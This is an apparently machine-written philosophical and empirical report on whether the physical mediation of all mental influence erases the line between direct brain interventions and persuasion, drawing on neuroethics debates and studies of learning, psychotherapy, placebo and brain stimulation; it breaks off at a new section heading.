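# Whether all influence on minds is physical, and whether that erases the line between direct and indirect influence

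## The claim that persuading someone is also altering their brain

Philosophers, lawyers and doctors commonly divide the ways of changing a person's mind into direct interventions and indirect influence. Direct interventions, such as drugs, brain surgery and electrical stimulation, act on the brain itself. Indirect influence, such as argument, teaching and talk therapy, works through what a person perceives and thinks. Most people feel that the difference matters. Teachers are expected to change students' opinions with evidence, but a teacher who produced the same change by slipping a drug into a student's coffee would be fired. Yet the evidence also changes the student's brain, since otherwise she could not remember it. Some writers conclude that no principled line separates the two groups.

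The dispute belongs mainly to neuroethics, the field that studies the moral questions brain science raises. A similar dispute has arisen over language models, the programs behind chatbots, because engineers can change what a model does either by rewording its instructions or by altering the numbers inside it.

No definition of "direct" satisfies everyone, though the central examples are common ground. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, a paper on attempts to improve people's moral decisions and conduct, put drugs on the direct side, along with several electrical techniques. In deep brain stimulation a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver current. In transcranial magnetic stimulation a coil near the scalp sets off currents in the tissue below. Against these they set education and therapy. Neil Levy, in *Changing our minds*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Neuroethics*,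 draws the boundary in much the same place: he calls evidence and argument the traditional way of changing a mind, and treats psychotherapy as in many ways an extension of it. (The fit is loose even there. Freud aimed at truth, but thought that simply telling patients the truth about their neuroses would not be enough.)

Whether the difference between direct and indirect influence matters is a practical question for universities and criminal courts. Greely, Sahakian, Harris and colleagues (2008), in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, cite a survey which estimated that almost 7% of students at US universities had taken prescription stimulants to improve their grades, and that on some campuses up to 25% had done so in the past year. A university that encourages tutoring but punishes students for taking the pills presumably thinks it can explain how the two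 differ. The stakes are higher in the courts, since some jurisdictions already give sex offenders drugs that lower testosterone. Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*, compares the ethics of such neurointerventions (physical or chemical interventions in the brain that alter mental states) with the ethics of prison. A judge may lock a man up and send him to counselling, partly in the hope of changing him. If the judge may not order a safe drug that would change him in the same way, there ought to be a reason, and the obvious candidate is that the drug acts directly and the counselling indirectly.

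### Supervenience and physical mediation

The argument against the distinction starts from the relation between minds and brains, and two ideas about that relation are easy to run together.

Supervenience is a relation of dependence in which a person's mental state cannot change without some change in the physical state it depends on. If a woman doubts on Monday that her brother is honest and trusts him on Friday, something physical differs between the two days. The reverse does not hold, since blood flow shifts and cells die all the time without changing her beliefs. Some philosophers add that the physical state has to include part of the thinker's surroundings, because what a thought is about can depend on them. That complication makes little difference when a conversation or a pill changes someone's mind.

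Supervenience tells us that a physical change accompanies every mental one. It does not tell us how the change came about. Physical mediation does: it is the fact that an influence reaches a mind only through a physical chain that ends in a change of brain state. Take a spoken sentence. The speaker's vocal folds disturb the air, the pressure waves move the listener's eardrum, small bones pass the motion on to the inner ear, and hair cells there convert it into signals that the auditory nerve carries to the brain. If the listener understands the sentence and remembers it, her brain is now in a different state from the one it was in before. A pill takes another road, through the gut and the bloodstream to receptors on nerve cells, and also ends in an altered brain. (How much is known about that last link in the case of words and learning is an empirical matter with a literature of its own.)

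This argument does not depend on physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical or depends wholly on what is. A dualist of the type Descartes made famous holds that the mind is non-physical and that mind and brain act on each other. She denies supervenience, because on her view two people with identical brains could think different things. She still knows that a person with blocked ears will not hear an argument, however good it is. On her account, speech reaches the mind through the ears and the brain, while the effects of a drug or an electrode reach it through the brain without involving the ears. She therefore accepts as readily as a physicalist does that these influences on the mind are physically mediated.

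Dualism gives a dualist one more place to draw a line. She can hold that the soul evaluates a sentence when it arrives but only undergoes the effects of a drug. This responds to a later step of the argument and doesn't challenge the first, that persuading someone also alters their brain. She could reject that step only by adopting a view like Leibniz's, now held by very few people, that mind and body never act on each other and only keep time together, like two well-made clocks.

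### The argument in five steps

Defenders of what this report calls the physical-mediation argument seldom spell out every step, but their reasoning goes roughly like this.

1. Every successful influence on a mind changes brain states through a physical chain.
2. So direct and indirect influences are alike in kind.
3. A principled line between them would need a difference in kind.
4. So there is no principled line between them.
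5. So the means by which someone changes a mind can matter only through their effects.

Step 1 restates physical mediation. Step 3 defines a principled line as one that rests on a feature that the cases on one side have and the cases on the other lack, and that explains why anyone would draw a line there. A principled line can still be blurry. Focquaert and Schermer, who defend a similar distinction, expect a continuum, with neurofeedback (in which a person learns to shift her own brain activity by watching a display of it) somewhere in the middle. If "a difference in kind" ruled out intermediate cases, step 3 would be false, since even day and night would not differ in kind.

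Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3. That leaves two moves to carry the weight.

The first is the move from step 1 to step 2. Influences that share a physical medium are alike in one respect, but a defender must also assume that no other respect matters. That assumption is open to challenge, since a forged banknote can be made of the same paper and ink as a real one and still not be legal tender.

The move from step 4 to step 5 gets less attention and is, if anything, shakier. Part of what is wrong with putting the drug in the student's coffee is that she did not know about it. Had she known what the drug would do and chosen to take it, the chemical and its effect on her opinion would have been the same, but the teacher's act would have been very different. So two uses of the same direct means can differ morally even when their effects on the brain match. Secrecy, force and deceit can be involved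 in using words as well as drugs, and erasing the line between direct and indirect influence would not change which acts involve them.

A defender of step 5 has two ways to respond. She can say that consent and honesty never matter in themselves, but that is a large moral claim, and nobody should expect to derive it from facts about how hearing works. Or she can count them among the effects, since the student who was tricked has lost some control over her own opinions, and the teacher's act caused that loss. The second response is much more attractive, but it makes step 5 a weaker claim than it first appears. Most people who care about the means do so because they think some means leave a person less in control. If loss of control counts as an effect, they can accept step 5 and still object to the same things.

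### Three things "no line" can mean

People who deny any line between direct and indirect influence may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in how much of ordinary opinion they would overturn.

The mildest version is that physics contains no line between direct and indirect influence. A physicist can tell a spoken sentence from a drug, since one arrives as pressure waves and the other as molecules. But she can also tell a drug from an electrode, and physics gives her no reason to group those two together and set the sentence apart. This version needs step 1 and a narrow reading of step 2, on which "alike in kind" means alike in physical kind. Opponents are hard to find. Even Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who thinks the law should treat direct and indirect interventions differently, says in *Why Means Matter* that his distinction does not rest on "crude mind–brain dualisms".

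A stronger version holds that no level of description, including physiology and psychology, supplies a line between direct and indirect influence. It requires steps 1 to 4, with step 2 read in its strongest form, that the two kinds of influence are alike in every respect that could ground a difference in kind. Step 1 cannot establish this alone, because it covers only physical chains and brain states. A defender would have to examine each candidate difference, such as whether the influence came through the senses or whether the person understood it, and show that none separates direct from indirect influence.

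Another claim is that no line between direct and indirect influence matters morally. This is the one with consequences for universities and judges. A defender who relies on the physical-mediation argument reaches it through the full-strength reading of step 4. If the two groups do not differ in any relevant way, there is no basis for a moral distinction between them. Step 5 is the stronger claim that nothing about the means of influence matters morally except its effects.

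But the moral claim does not depend on the bolder version. Someone can accept that any psychologist could tell persuasion from medication and still think the difference matters no more morally than the difference between a tablet and an injection. This seems the better way to defend the claim, and it relies very little on facts about the brain. It requires a moral argument about what makes the bad cases of influence bad, and whether that feature occurs in both direct and indirect influence.

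### Greely on offenders and students

The most quoted statement of the view comes from a 2008 law review article on neuroscience and criminal justice by Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford. As Focquaert and Schermer quote him, he sees "no qualitative difference" between acting directly to change a criminal's brain and acting indirectly "to achieve similar ends". The direct methods he lists are drugs, surgery, deep brain stimulation and vaccines, provided they prove safe and effective, and the indirect ones are punishment, rehabilitation, cognitive therapy and parole conditions.

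Greely applies "no qualitative difference" only to means that are equally safe and aim at similar results, so his claim is weaker than the phrase alone suggests, which is that there is no line at any level. His sentence comes close to saying that the choice of means is neutral once the effects match. His list of indirect means also leaves out argument. It includes punishment and parole conditions, which work by threat and restriction, and an offender has no more say over them than over a court-ordered injection. Seeing no great difference between a compulsory drug and a prison sentence is much easier than seeing none between a compulsory drug and a conversation, and Greely's sentence doesn't support the second comparison. Cognitive therapy comes nearest to conversation, though a court can order that too.

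The commentary on cognitive enhancement that Greely and six other writers published in *Nature* the same year comes closer to the physical-mediation argument. Cognitive enhancement means improving abilities such as attention and memory in people who are already well. Greely and colleagues place drugs in the same general category as education, good health habits and information technology. They concede that some differences between enhancements matter morally: education takes effort while sleep takes none, nutrition is invasive in a way that reading is not, and access to the internet is less equal than access to exercise. Drugs take little effort, enter the body and are unequally available, but the authors find that none of these features is a reasonable ground for prohibition, and familiar enhancements share each of them.

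"Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy" argues that altering brain function does not distinguish drugs from other enhancements, because "any intervention that enhances cognition" does the same. It cites research on neural changes from exercise, nutrition and sleep, as well as from instruction and reading, and concludes that the drugs "seem morally equivalent" to more familiar enhancements.

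The premise that all influence on minds is physical fully answers someone who objects to a study drug because it changes the brain, since revision changes the brain too, but it doesn't fully answer someone who objects to *how* the drug changes it. One such objection is that drugs short-circuit personal agency. The paper's separate reply to this is only a remark that others have already persuasively rejected arguments of that sort.

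Greely and colleagues do not yet extend the equivalence to compulsion. They observe that nearly all children must go to school, which substantially restricts their liberty, but they say that schools, employers and governments should not generally require anyone to take enhancing drugs. They add that this position might be revisited for enhancements that prove sufficiently safe and effective, which suggests that their apparent retreat from moral equivalence is based on the risks of present drugs, not on how directly drugs act. Greely later described the commentary's thesis as the claim that there was nothing inherently wrong with using drugs for enhancement, which is compatible with many objections to particular uses.

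The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* notes that education aims to enhance students' cognition and does so by changing their brains. It reports that proponents of enhancement see no principled difference between such routine practices and the use of drugs or other neurotechnologies. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg call education, training and external information devices "conventional" because these are often well established and culturally accepted. That classification is based on custom, so it does not match the distinction between direct and indirect influence. Caffeine, for example, is well established but acts on the brain chemically.

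### Levy's challenge to the presumption

Levy instead starts from the "presumption in favor of traditional means of changing minds" and asks what could justify it. The contents list of his *Neuroethics* gives the main worries as headings: authenticity, self-knowledge and personal growth, the mechanization of the self, and the treatment of symptoms in place of causes. The worry about mechanization is that a person who adjusts her moods with chemicals has begun to treat herself as a machine. The next chapter adds the worries that enhancement is cheating and that it will deepen inequality.

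In *The presumption against direct manipulation*, Levy points out that many people, including philosophers and neuroscientists, judge an intervention by its purpose. They regard treating a disease as permissible and perhaps obligatory, but enhancing a normal capacity as a luxury at best. This is a problem for anyone who is sure that they object to directness. If they accept a drug for depression but are suspicious of the same drug for extra cheerfulness, their suspicion must have some other source, because both uses are equally direct. Greely (2012), in *Direct Brain Interventions to “Treat” Disfavored Human Behaviors*, relies on the same pattern. He expects people to readily accept direct interventions when a brain disease causes the behaviour, and asks how they will respond when society merely dislikes it.

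Levy proposes the parity principle, which Focquaert and Schermer quote from the book: we ought to treat internal and external interventions on a par unless we can identify ethically relevant differences between them. The principle allows that such differences may exist, but it requires anyone who wants to treat a pill and a lesson differently to name one. Focquaert and Schermer accept the principle and try to meet this burden of proof by arguing that what matters is whether the change demands the person's own effort and involvement.

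One can use the principle to test each worry in turn. If inequality counts against study drugs, it also counts against private tutors, who give some students an advantage too. In response to the complaint that drugs make success too easy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think we should give up cars for horses because riding takes more effort. Such worries are about fairness or effort, and they do not match the boundary between direct and indirect influence. None of this relies on step 2, since Levy can accept that the two kinds of influence differ in many ways and ask which of the differences should trouble us.

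In a later talk Levy puts the principle more strongly, saying that the means of an intervention is irrelevant to its moral status and that what matters is how it affects the agent. This is step 5, with effects on the agent understood to include her control over her own states and whether those states reflect who she is. He is answering Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who argue that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so leave her with less control over the result. Levy replies that an influence a person does process psychologically may be just as destructive of control, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He also denies that the distinction is useful even as a rule of thumb, because for now and the foreseeable future indirect influences threaten our autonomy far more often, and more deeply, than direct ones.

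That last claim is empirical, and it shows that parity does not always favour the drug. Greely and his co-authors use the likeness between pills and lessons to argue for more freedom to take pills. Someone who accepts Levy's claim about autonomy could use the same likeness to ask why we are so relaxed about influences that come in through the eyes and ears.

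## Evidence that words, learning and expectation change the brain

Step 1 of the argument claims that every influence on a mind is physically mediated. No set of experiments could show this, but researchers can look at cases where a sceptic might expect an exception, such as a patient who overcomes a phobia through talk therapy, or a man whose pain eases because a nurse told him it would.

Most of these experiments compare measurements of the brain before and after an influence. A difference shows that something physical changed along with the mind, though the change might be a by-product. A few experimenters provide stronger evidence by blocking a suspected physical link to see whether the influence still works, or by activating the link themselves to see whether the usual mental result follows.

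### Learning in sea slugs and taxi drivers

Some of the most detailed evidence about learning in single cells comes from Aplysia, a large sea slug with about 20,000 neurons. The neuroscientist Eric Kandel chose it for its simple nervous system. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, the spout through which it expels water. This response fades if a harmless touch is repeated (habituation). After a shock to the tail, even a light touch sets off an exaggerated response (sensitisation).

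Kandel's group could find the same sensory and motor cells in one animal after another and record from them. After sensitisation, a sensory cell released more chemical transmitter onto the motor cell, and after habituation it released less. Learning had changed the synapses, the connections between the cells. According to Scientific American's *Eric Kandel*, the slug experiments showed that animals learn by strengthening synapses or building new ones, and that genes in nerve cells respond to experience as this happens. Kandel shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for these discoveries.

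Kandel had already drawn the connection to human conversation in "Psychotherapy and the Single Synapse", an essay of 1979. Much of the essay concerns what biology owes to psychiatry. *Neurobiology of Memory*, an editorial that introduces a reprint, describes it as an account of how clinical psychiatry frames the questions that cell biologists then pursue. One of Kandel's examples is the effect of early deprivation on the developing brain. He cited David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that closing one eye of a young animal alters its visual cortex. Some psychiatrists were skeptical at first. In *Psychiatry, Psychoanalysis, and the New Biology of Mind*, a reviewer recalls hearing an early version of the essay as a trainee and being "a bit incredulous that snails could teach us anything" about human beings.

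Kandel later told an audience of psychiatrists that, insofar as psychotherapy produces enduring changes in behaviour, "it does so by producing enduring changes in peoples' brains" (*Kandel Uses Lecture to Change Minds Of Psychiatrists*, Psychiatric News). He inferred this from what biologists knew about memory. The inference was reasonable, but a change in a gill reflex is very different from a change of opinion.

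London taxi drivers are closer to the disputed cases, because they learn knowledge they can state and use. Trainees must memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station to get a licence, which typically takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 male trainees at the start of training and 31 male controls who were not training. The trainees who would later qualify showed no difference from the others in IQ, memory or brain structure at that stage. Three to four years later, the researchers rescanned 39 trainees who had qualified and 20 who had not. Those who had qualified now had more grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies of neurons, in the posterior hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory. Neither the other trainees nor the controls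 showed a significant change anywhere in the brain.

These men were not randomly assigned to pass or fail. Those who qualified had studied about 35 hours a week, compared with about 17 for the rest, and Woollett and Maguire acknowledge that they may also have had a genetic predisposition to this sort of brain change. These are good reasons to doubt that everyone who took up the training would get the same growth. But they don't provide an exception to step 1, since on any reading the men's brains changed as they learned.

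The men who failed had also learned a good deal. At the second test they were better than the controls at judging how close London landmarks are to each other, yet their scans showed no change. Presumably their brains had changed in ways too fine for a scan that measures volumes of tissue, since a synapse can strengthen without anything visibly growing. An unchanged scan is therefore poor evidence against step 1. For the same reason, scans cannot justify the belief that *all* learning is physical. That belief rests on work like Kandel's, where researchers could watch the connections themselves, and on the lack of any credible alternative account of where a memory is kept.

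### Talking treatments and drugs

Researchers can compare direct intervention with indirect influence by giving some patients a drug and others with the same illness psychotherapy. Lewis Baxter and colleagues did this in 1992 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat rituals such as hand-washing. Nine patients took the antidepressant fluoxetine, and nine had behaviour therapy, in which they faced whatever set off their rituals and practised holding back. Baxter's team used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer, to measure how much glucose each part of the brain used before and after treatment. Glucose use fell in the right caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, in patients who improved on either treatment, but did not fall significantly in those who did not improve.

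A follow-up, *Systematic Changes in Cerebral Glucose Metabolic Rate After Successful Behavior Modification Treatment*, replicated the caudate change after behaviour therapy. *Local cerebral glucose metabolic rates in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (1990), an earlier drug study, matches less well. Its eight patients took clomipramine, an older antidepressant, and the fall in metabolism that distinguished good responders was in the *left* caudate. With groups this small, it is hard to know whether the difference means anything.

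Tomas Furmark and colleagues at Uppsala University reported a similar convergence in 2002 for social phobia, an intense fear of being judged by others. They used PET to scan 18 patients giving a speech. Six then took the antidepressant citalopram, six had cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and six stayed on a waiting list. Both treatments reduced anxiety and the response of the amygdala, a region central to processing fear, while the patients on the waiting list showed neither change.

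With only six people per group, a study can detect a large change that both treatments produce, but it will often miss a moderate change that only one of them produces. Finding no difference between the treatments is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only an unusually large result will pass the statistical test.

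The likeness largely disappeared when researchers pooled many studies. *Neural effects of antidepressant medication and psychological treatments* (Nord, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) combined 17 imaging studies of psychotherapy (276 patients) with 24 of antidepressants (343 patients). Its method takes the coordinates at which each study reports a change, blurs them to allow for uncertainty about location, and identifies where results from separate studies cluster more than chance would predict. Changes after antidepressants clustered in the amygdala, and changes after psychotherapy clustered in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The analysis found no region where the two sets of changes overlapped, even with a relaxed statistical threshold. However, both sites belong to a wider network that is active when people respond to emotional material, so the treatments may act on one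 system at different points.

This doesn't flatly contradict Baxter and Furmark. Nord and colleagues included patients whether or not they improved, while Baxter's result concerned those who did. The scans also came at different times, with a median gap of 56 days for drugs and 84 for therapy. Failing to find an overlap also doesn't show that there is none. Nord and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned 55 people with anxiety or depression to CBT or to an SSRI, the class of antidepressant that includes fluoxetine and citalopram. Its researchers found only overlapping changes.

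The newest meta-analysis, *Prefrontal-limbic circuit modulation in anxiety disorders* (Qiu, Ren and colleagues, August 2026), covers 27 studies and 561 patients with panic disorder, social anxiety or specific phobias. Psychotherapy was associated mainly with lower activity in three frontal areas and the caudate, and medication with lower activity in one small spot in the right uncus, which adjoins the amygdala. This roughly matches Nord's division, with therapy linked to the front of the brain and drugs to the emotional regions beneath, but it may not confirm it.

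It is weak confirmation. The paper does not correct its threshold for the number of places searched, includes no statistical comparison between the two treatments, and describes its findings as exploratory. Only seven of the studies involved medication, with 113 patients in total, 47 of them from a single study. The one medication cluster measures 256 cubic millimetres, just above the minimum of 250. The two meta-analyses agree only loosely about the frontal lobe, since their medial frontal sites are more than three centimetres apart. The paper's table also wrongly lists Furmark's 2002 trial as a functional MRI study of spider phobia.

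The studies agree that talking treatments alter brain function, which is all that Step 1 requires. It is still unclear whether therapy and drugs alter it in the same places, but the best-powered comparison so far suggests that they mostly don't.

### Expectation and pain

A placebo contains no active drug, so any relief beyond the ordinary course of the illness has to come from what the patient expects or has learned to associate with treatment. Placebo relief is therefore a good case for testing whether an influence can work without a chain of physical causes.

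In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave placebos to patients in pain after tooth extractions. They also gave naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, the ones morphine acts on. Patients whose pain had responded to the placebo reported more pain after receiving naloxone. The natural explanation is that expecting relief had caused the patients' brains to release their own opioids, and that naloxone then blocked the effect. If the patients had only reported less pain out of politeness, naloxone should have made no difference.

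*Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect* records two objections to the experiment: the control groups were inadequate, and naloxone might increase pain by itself. The same history says that later studies confirmed the result, but the evidence is mixed. *Naltrexone during pain conditioning*, a report of a trial with a related blocker, says that naloxone only partly blocked placebo relief in Levine's experiment and that the evidence since then is inconclusive, because some experimenters have found that naloxone has no effect on it.

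Part of the trouble may be that there is more than one kind of placebo relief. Fields and Levine proposed in 1984 that it has an opioid and a non-opioid component. *Placebo Analgesia, Acupuncture and Sham Surgery* describes an emerging idea that expectation works through opioids, while relief learned by conditioning may depend on something else. An experiment in rats does not quite fit this idea. In *A Context-Based Analgesia Model in Rats*, researchers trained the animals to associate one setting with a cooler hot plate, after which they took longer to react to heat there. In a test with ten rats, the opioid blocker naloxone abolished this learned relief, while an injection of salt water did not affect it.

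Imaging supports the opioid account without relying on naloxone. *Neurobiological and neurochemical mechanisms of placebo analgesia* describes an experiment in which researchers injected strong salt solution into a jaw muscle to cause pain, then gave a placebo infusion and suggested that it would help. To detect opioid release, they used a PET tracer that competes with the body's own opioids for receptors. They found release in two frontal regions during the placebo infusion.

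In the best experiment on words, all the patients took the same drug but were told different things about it. In *Revisiting the SSRI vs. placebo debate in the treatment of social anxiety*, Furmark, Wahlstedt and Faria (2025) describe how their group gave 46 people with social anxiety disorder the same dose of the SSRI escitalopram for nine weeks. A psychiatrist told some of them truthfully what they were taking. The rest were told they were getting an "active placebo", which would only imitate the drug's side effects. Half of the informed patients made a clinically significant improvement, against 14% of the deceived ones. Average symptoms fell in both groups, but the effect was twice as large among the informed (a Cohen's *d* of 2.24 against 1.13, measured in standard deviations).

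Twenty-seven of the patients also had PET scans. Escitalopram blocks the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin after a nerve cell releases it, and it occupied the same share of these transporters in both groups, 78% on average. The availability of the dopamine transporter, however, fell in the informed group and rose in the deceived group, and patients in whom it fell tended to improve more. Because both groups took the same drug but the psychiatrist described it to them differently, the words are the most likely cause of the difference.

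However, the scanned groups had only 14 and 13 people, and *Expectancy effects on serotonin and dopamine transporters during SSRI treatment*, which reports the scans, notes that the groups' dopamine measurements already differed in one part of the thalamus before treatment. The study also didn't include a group who thought they were taking escitalopram but got nothing, which would have completely isolated the effect of the belief.

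### Producing memories and intentions by stimulation

If memories and intentions depend on brain states, then artificially creating the right brain state should produce them without their usual causes. Steve Ramirez and colleagues tested this with a fear memory in 2013. They used mice engineered so that nerve cells active during a chosen period would make a light-sensitive protein. As the mice explored a harmless box, active cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, were tagged this way, so that light could later reactivate them. The researchers then put the mice in a second box and gave them electric shocks while shining light on those cells. When the mice returned to the first box, where they had never been shocked, they froze, which *Revolutions in Neuroscience* describes as the characteristic fear response of rodents.

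*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) presents this result as the last in a series of findings. Researchers had already learned to label the cells that take part in a particular memory, and had found that activating the cells labelled during a frightening experience was enough to bring back the fear. That earlier finding, also described in *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation*, matters as much for the argument as the false memory does, because a pulse of light replaced the sight or smell of the place that a mouse normally needs to recall the fear.

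The mice felt a real shock in the ordinary way, and light supplied the other half of the association, which they had acquired by walking round a box. The popular description of this work as "implanting" a memory therefore overstates it. The location of the cells also mattered. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that reactivating cells in a neighbouring region, CA1, did not create a false memory. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* calls the memory created by this work a hybrid, and considers it unclear whether artificial activation involves the same content as natural recall.

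Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) applied electric current to the surface of the brain in seven patients who were awake during surgery and could report what they felt. When the current reached the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back and side of the head, patients reported a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. At higher intensities they believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the current reached the premotor cortex, further forward, patients' limbs moved but they denied it. *Neuropsychology of the parietal lobe* cites such findings as evidence that a conscious intention to move can occur independently of the movement.

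Desmurget's patients were surgical patients, and only some of them had current applied to the parietal lobe. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one had a tumour close to the stimulated site, which may have reorganised the surrounding cortex. The same study applied magnetic pulses over a parietal area and produced no sensation of movement. It does not present this as a failed replication, because its site was mostly different, its bursts were much shorter, and it tested for a feeling of moving, whereas Desmurget's patients had reported an urge to move.

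The effect of a direct intervention such as brain stimulation can depend on the person's own thoughts, much as the effect of escitalopram depended on what the psychiatrist had told the patient. In *How Thoughts Give Rise to Action* (Zschorlich and Köhling, 2013), volunteers received a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex that was just strong enough to make the forearm muscles respond. When they had no particular intention, their muscle activity was weak and had no definite direction. When they intended a movement, that intention determined the direction and force of the movement that followed the pulse.

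### A shared end state and a shared process

The experiments support step 1 about as strongly as experiments can support such a general claim. Words, lessons, drugs, light and electric current all act on the brain, and researchers have found no influence on the mind that bypasses it. There is much less evidence for the separate claim that these influences all work in the same way.

Two influences share an end state if they leave the brain in the same condition, and a process if they bring it there by the same steps. Baxter's caudate result and Furmark's amygdala result are evidence of a shared end state, at least in part of the brain. They provide almost no evidence about process, because scans taken before and after treatment don't record the steps in between.

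Even when two treatments lead to the same brain state, that may be weak evidence that they work the same way. Furmark's group pooled three trials with 72 socially anxious patients and compared those who had improved on an SSRI with those who had improved on a placebo. More people responded to the drug (57% against 30%). Both sets of responders showed the same drop in amygdala activity while they spoke in public. But the researchers had selected both sets because they had become calmer. Lower amygdala activity may simply be the physical side of being less anxious about speaking, in which case any effective treatment would produce it, however it worked.

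Whether two treatments lead to the same end state also depends on what researchers measure. In *Serotonin and dopamine transporter availability in social anxiety disorder after combined treatment*, Hjorth, Frick and colleagues (2022) gave all their patients internet-based CBT, half with escitalopram and half with a placebo. Both groups improved. In the 24 people who completed the scans, escitalopram occupied more than 80% of serotonin transporters. CBT with a placebo blocked none, and the number of available transporters rose in the raphe nuclei, the brainstem's main source of serotonin. Uppsala University's press release, *SSRIs and CBT lead to changes in the brain*, somewhat loosely presents this as a contrast between drugs and therapy, though every patient had therapy and only the drug differed. The same research group's results on amygdala activity in the same disorder had suggested that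 the treatments converge, but the transporter results suggest that they diverge.

A neater case comes from a mouse experiment that *The future of integrative neuroscience* describes. Researchers gave mice a signal that ended in a shock, then presented a second, neutral stimulus a few hours later, while the cells that had recorded the shock were still unusually excitable. Some of the same cells became part of the memory of the neutral stimulus, and the next day the mice responded to it with fear. Like Ramirez's mice, they had come to fear something that had never hurt them, but the cause was the timing of two experiences rather than light that forced two sets of cells to fire together.

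Placebo relief is evidence that words and drugs do not work by wholly separate processes. Placebos and the opioid drug remifentanil affect the same brain regions, and when naloxone stops placebo relief, it does so at the receptors on which opioid drugs act. The last part of the process is therefore partly shared, but the earlier part differs. An injection delivers the opioid from outside, while a promise of relief has to get the brain to release its own. Brain scans cannot settle whether this is a difference in kind, but it has practical consequences. A patient who speaks no English will get little from a promise made in English, apart from whatever she can read in the doctor's manner, but morphine will still work on her.

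## What "direct" could mean, tested on cases

A morphine injection and a doctor's promise of relief may act on the same receptors, but by different routes. People who call the injection "direct" presumably mean something about its route, though it is hard to say what. In the Yale Law Journal, Mendlow describes a right of mental integrity as a right to be free from "direct and forcible manipulation" of one's mind. A judge applying this right would need to know which manipulations are direct.

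Much of the best material comes from the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer*, published in August 2015. It contains four commentaries on the paper in which Focquaert and Schermer argue that the means of moral enhancement matter, along with their replies. The contributors consider several meanings of "direct". An intervention might be direct because it takes fewer steps, targets the brain, bypasses the senses, needs no participation, or leaves the person less control.

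A usable definition has to count drugs and electrodes as direct influences and argument, teaching and talk therapy as indirect ones, since nobody disputes those examples. We can then use more unusual cases to test whether the definition separates them for a good reason.

### Fewer or faster steps

An influence might be more direct if fewer causal steps lie between the influencer's act and the change of mind, or if those steps take less time. Similarly, a direct train makes fewer stops, and a direct flight usually arrives sooner.

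Bublitz's commentary compares a person who watches psychedelic patterns on a large screen with one who swallows a drug that makes her see such patterns. Suppose both have the same prolonged visual experience, and ignore any side effects. Light from the screen strikes the retina and immediately sets off a cascade of processes in the brain. The drug has to get through digestion and metabolism and cross the blood–brain barrier (the lining that keeps most substances in the blood away from nerve cells) before it can alter the visual system. Bublitz suspects that the screen is the more direct influence, although people would normally say the drug is.

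If direct influence means fast influence, an insult is more direct than an antidepressant, because an insult hurts within a second and an antidepressant usually takes weeks to lift someone's mood. The definition works for electrodes, since current changes the firing of nerve cells almost at once, but it fails for pills, which are half of the standard examples of direct influence. Defining directness by the number of steps is also arbitrary, since a physiologist could divide the path from the retina to the visual cortex into three steps or three thousand.

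It would be better to count only psychological steps. An argument changes a listener's opinion after she has heard it, understood it and found it convincing, whereas a drug that changed her opinion would skip all three steps. A pill is then direct however slowly it dissolves. The result is awkward for Bublitz's pair, because hardly anything psychological comes between the patterns on the screen and the experience of seeing them, so watching is about as direct as swallowing the drug. Perhaps that is right for bare sensations. But length and speed no longer matter, and the definition depends entirely on what counts as a psychological step.

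### Aiming at the brain

In Focquaert and Schermer's paper, direct interventions are meant to change the brain and thereby alter thought and behaviour, while indirect influence is meant to change thought and behaviour and rewires the brain as a result.

Bublitz calls this picture "metaphysically dubious and morally dangerous". His argument rests on physical mediation and supervenience, which hold for talk therapy as much as for brain stimulation. He thinks that, given both, it makes no sense to speak of changing the mind directly and the brain only indirectly, or the reverse, unless the two are separable, as dualists believe. He considers the picture dangerous because it prejudices the moral assessment.

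He also objects to the word "aim". Only people aim at things, and they can describe the same aim in two ways. A doctor may prescribe an antidepressant to raise serotonin levels, but she ultimately wants to relieve the depression. A trauma therapist can call her target the memory or the engram, the physical trace that stores it. Bublitz thinks the choice of words makes no substantive difference.

In their reply, Focquaert and Schermer concede that distinctions based on whether the mind or the brain is the prime target are "ontologically meaningless", meaning that they correspond to no difference in what exists. They also accept that the distinction between direct and indirect can't be based on aims, because someone who takes a pill for anxiety and someone who sees a therapist for it both want to be less anxious.

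I say "gave way", but they gave way on one definition only.

They still hold that talk therapy, drugs and deep brain stimulation are "very different processes" that can produce the same or similar effects.

Bublitz's point about aims goes slightly too far. People can aim at a thing under one description and not under another. A teacher who has never heard of synapses aims to change her pupils' beliefs, and it would be odd to say she is aiming at their synapses, though she changes those too. So aiming at a mind differs from aiming at a brain, but the difference doesn't match the standard examples of direct and indirect influence. A depressed man who takes fluoxetine because he wants to enjoy his children's company again is aiming at his mind with a drug. A therapist who had read Baxter's study of obsessive-compulsive disorder might use behaviour therapy to reduce glucose use in a patient's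 caudate nucleus, and she would be aiming at a brain by talking. If aims determined whether an influence is direct, the drug would count as indirect and the therapy as direct.

### Entering other than through the senses

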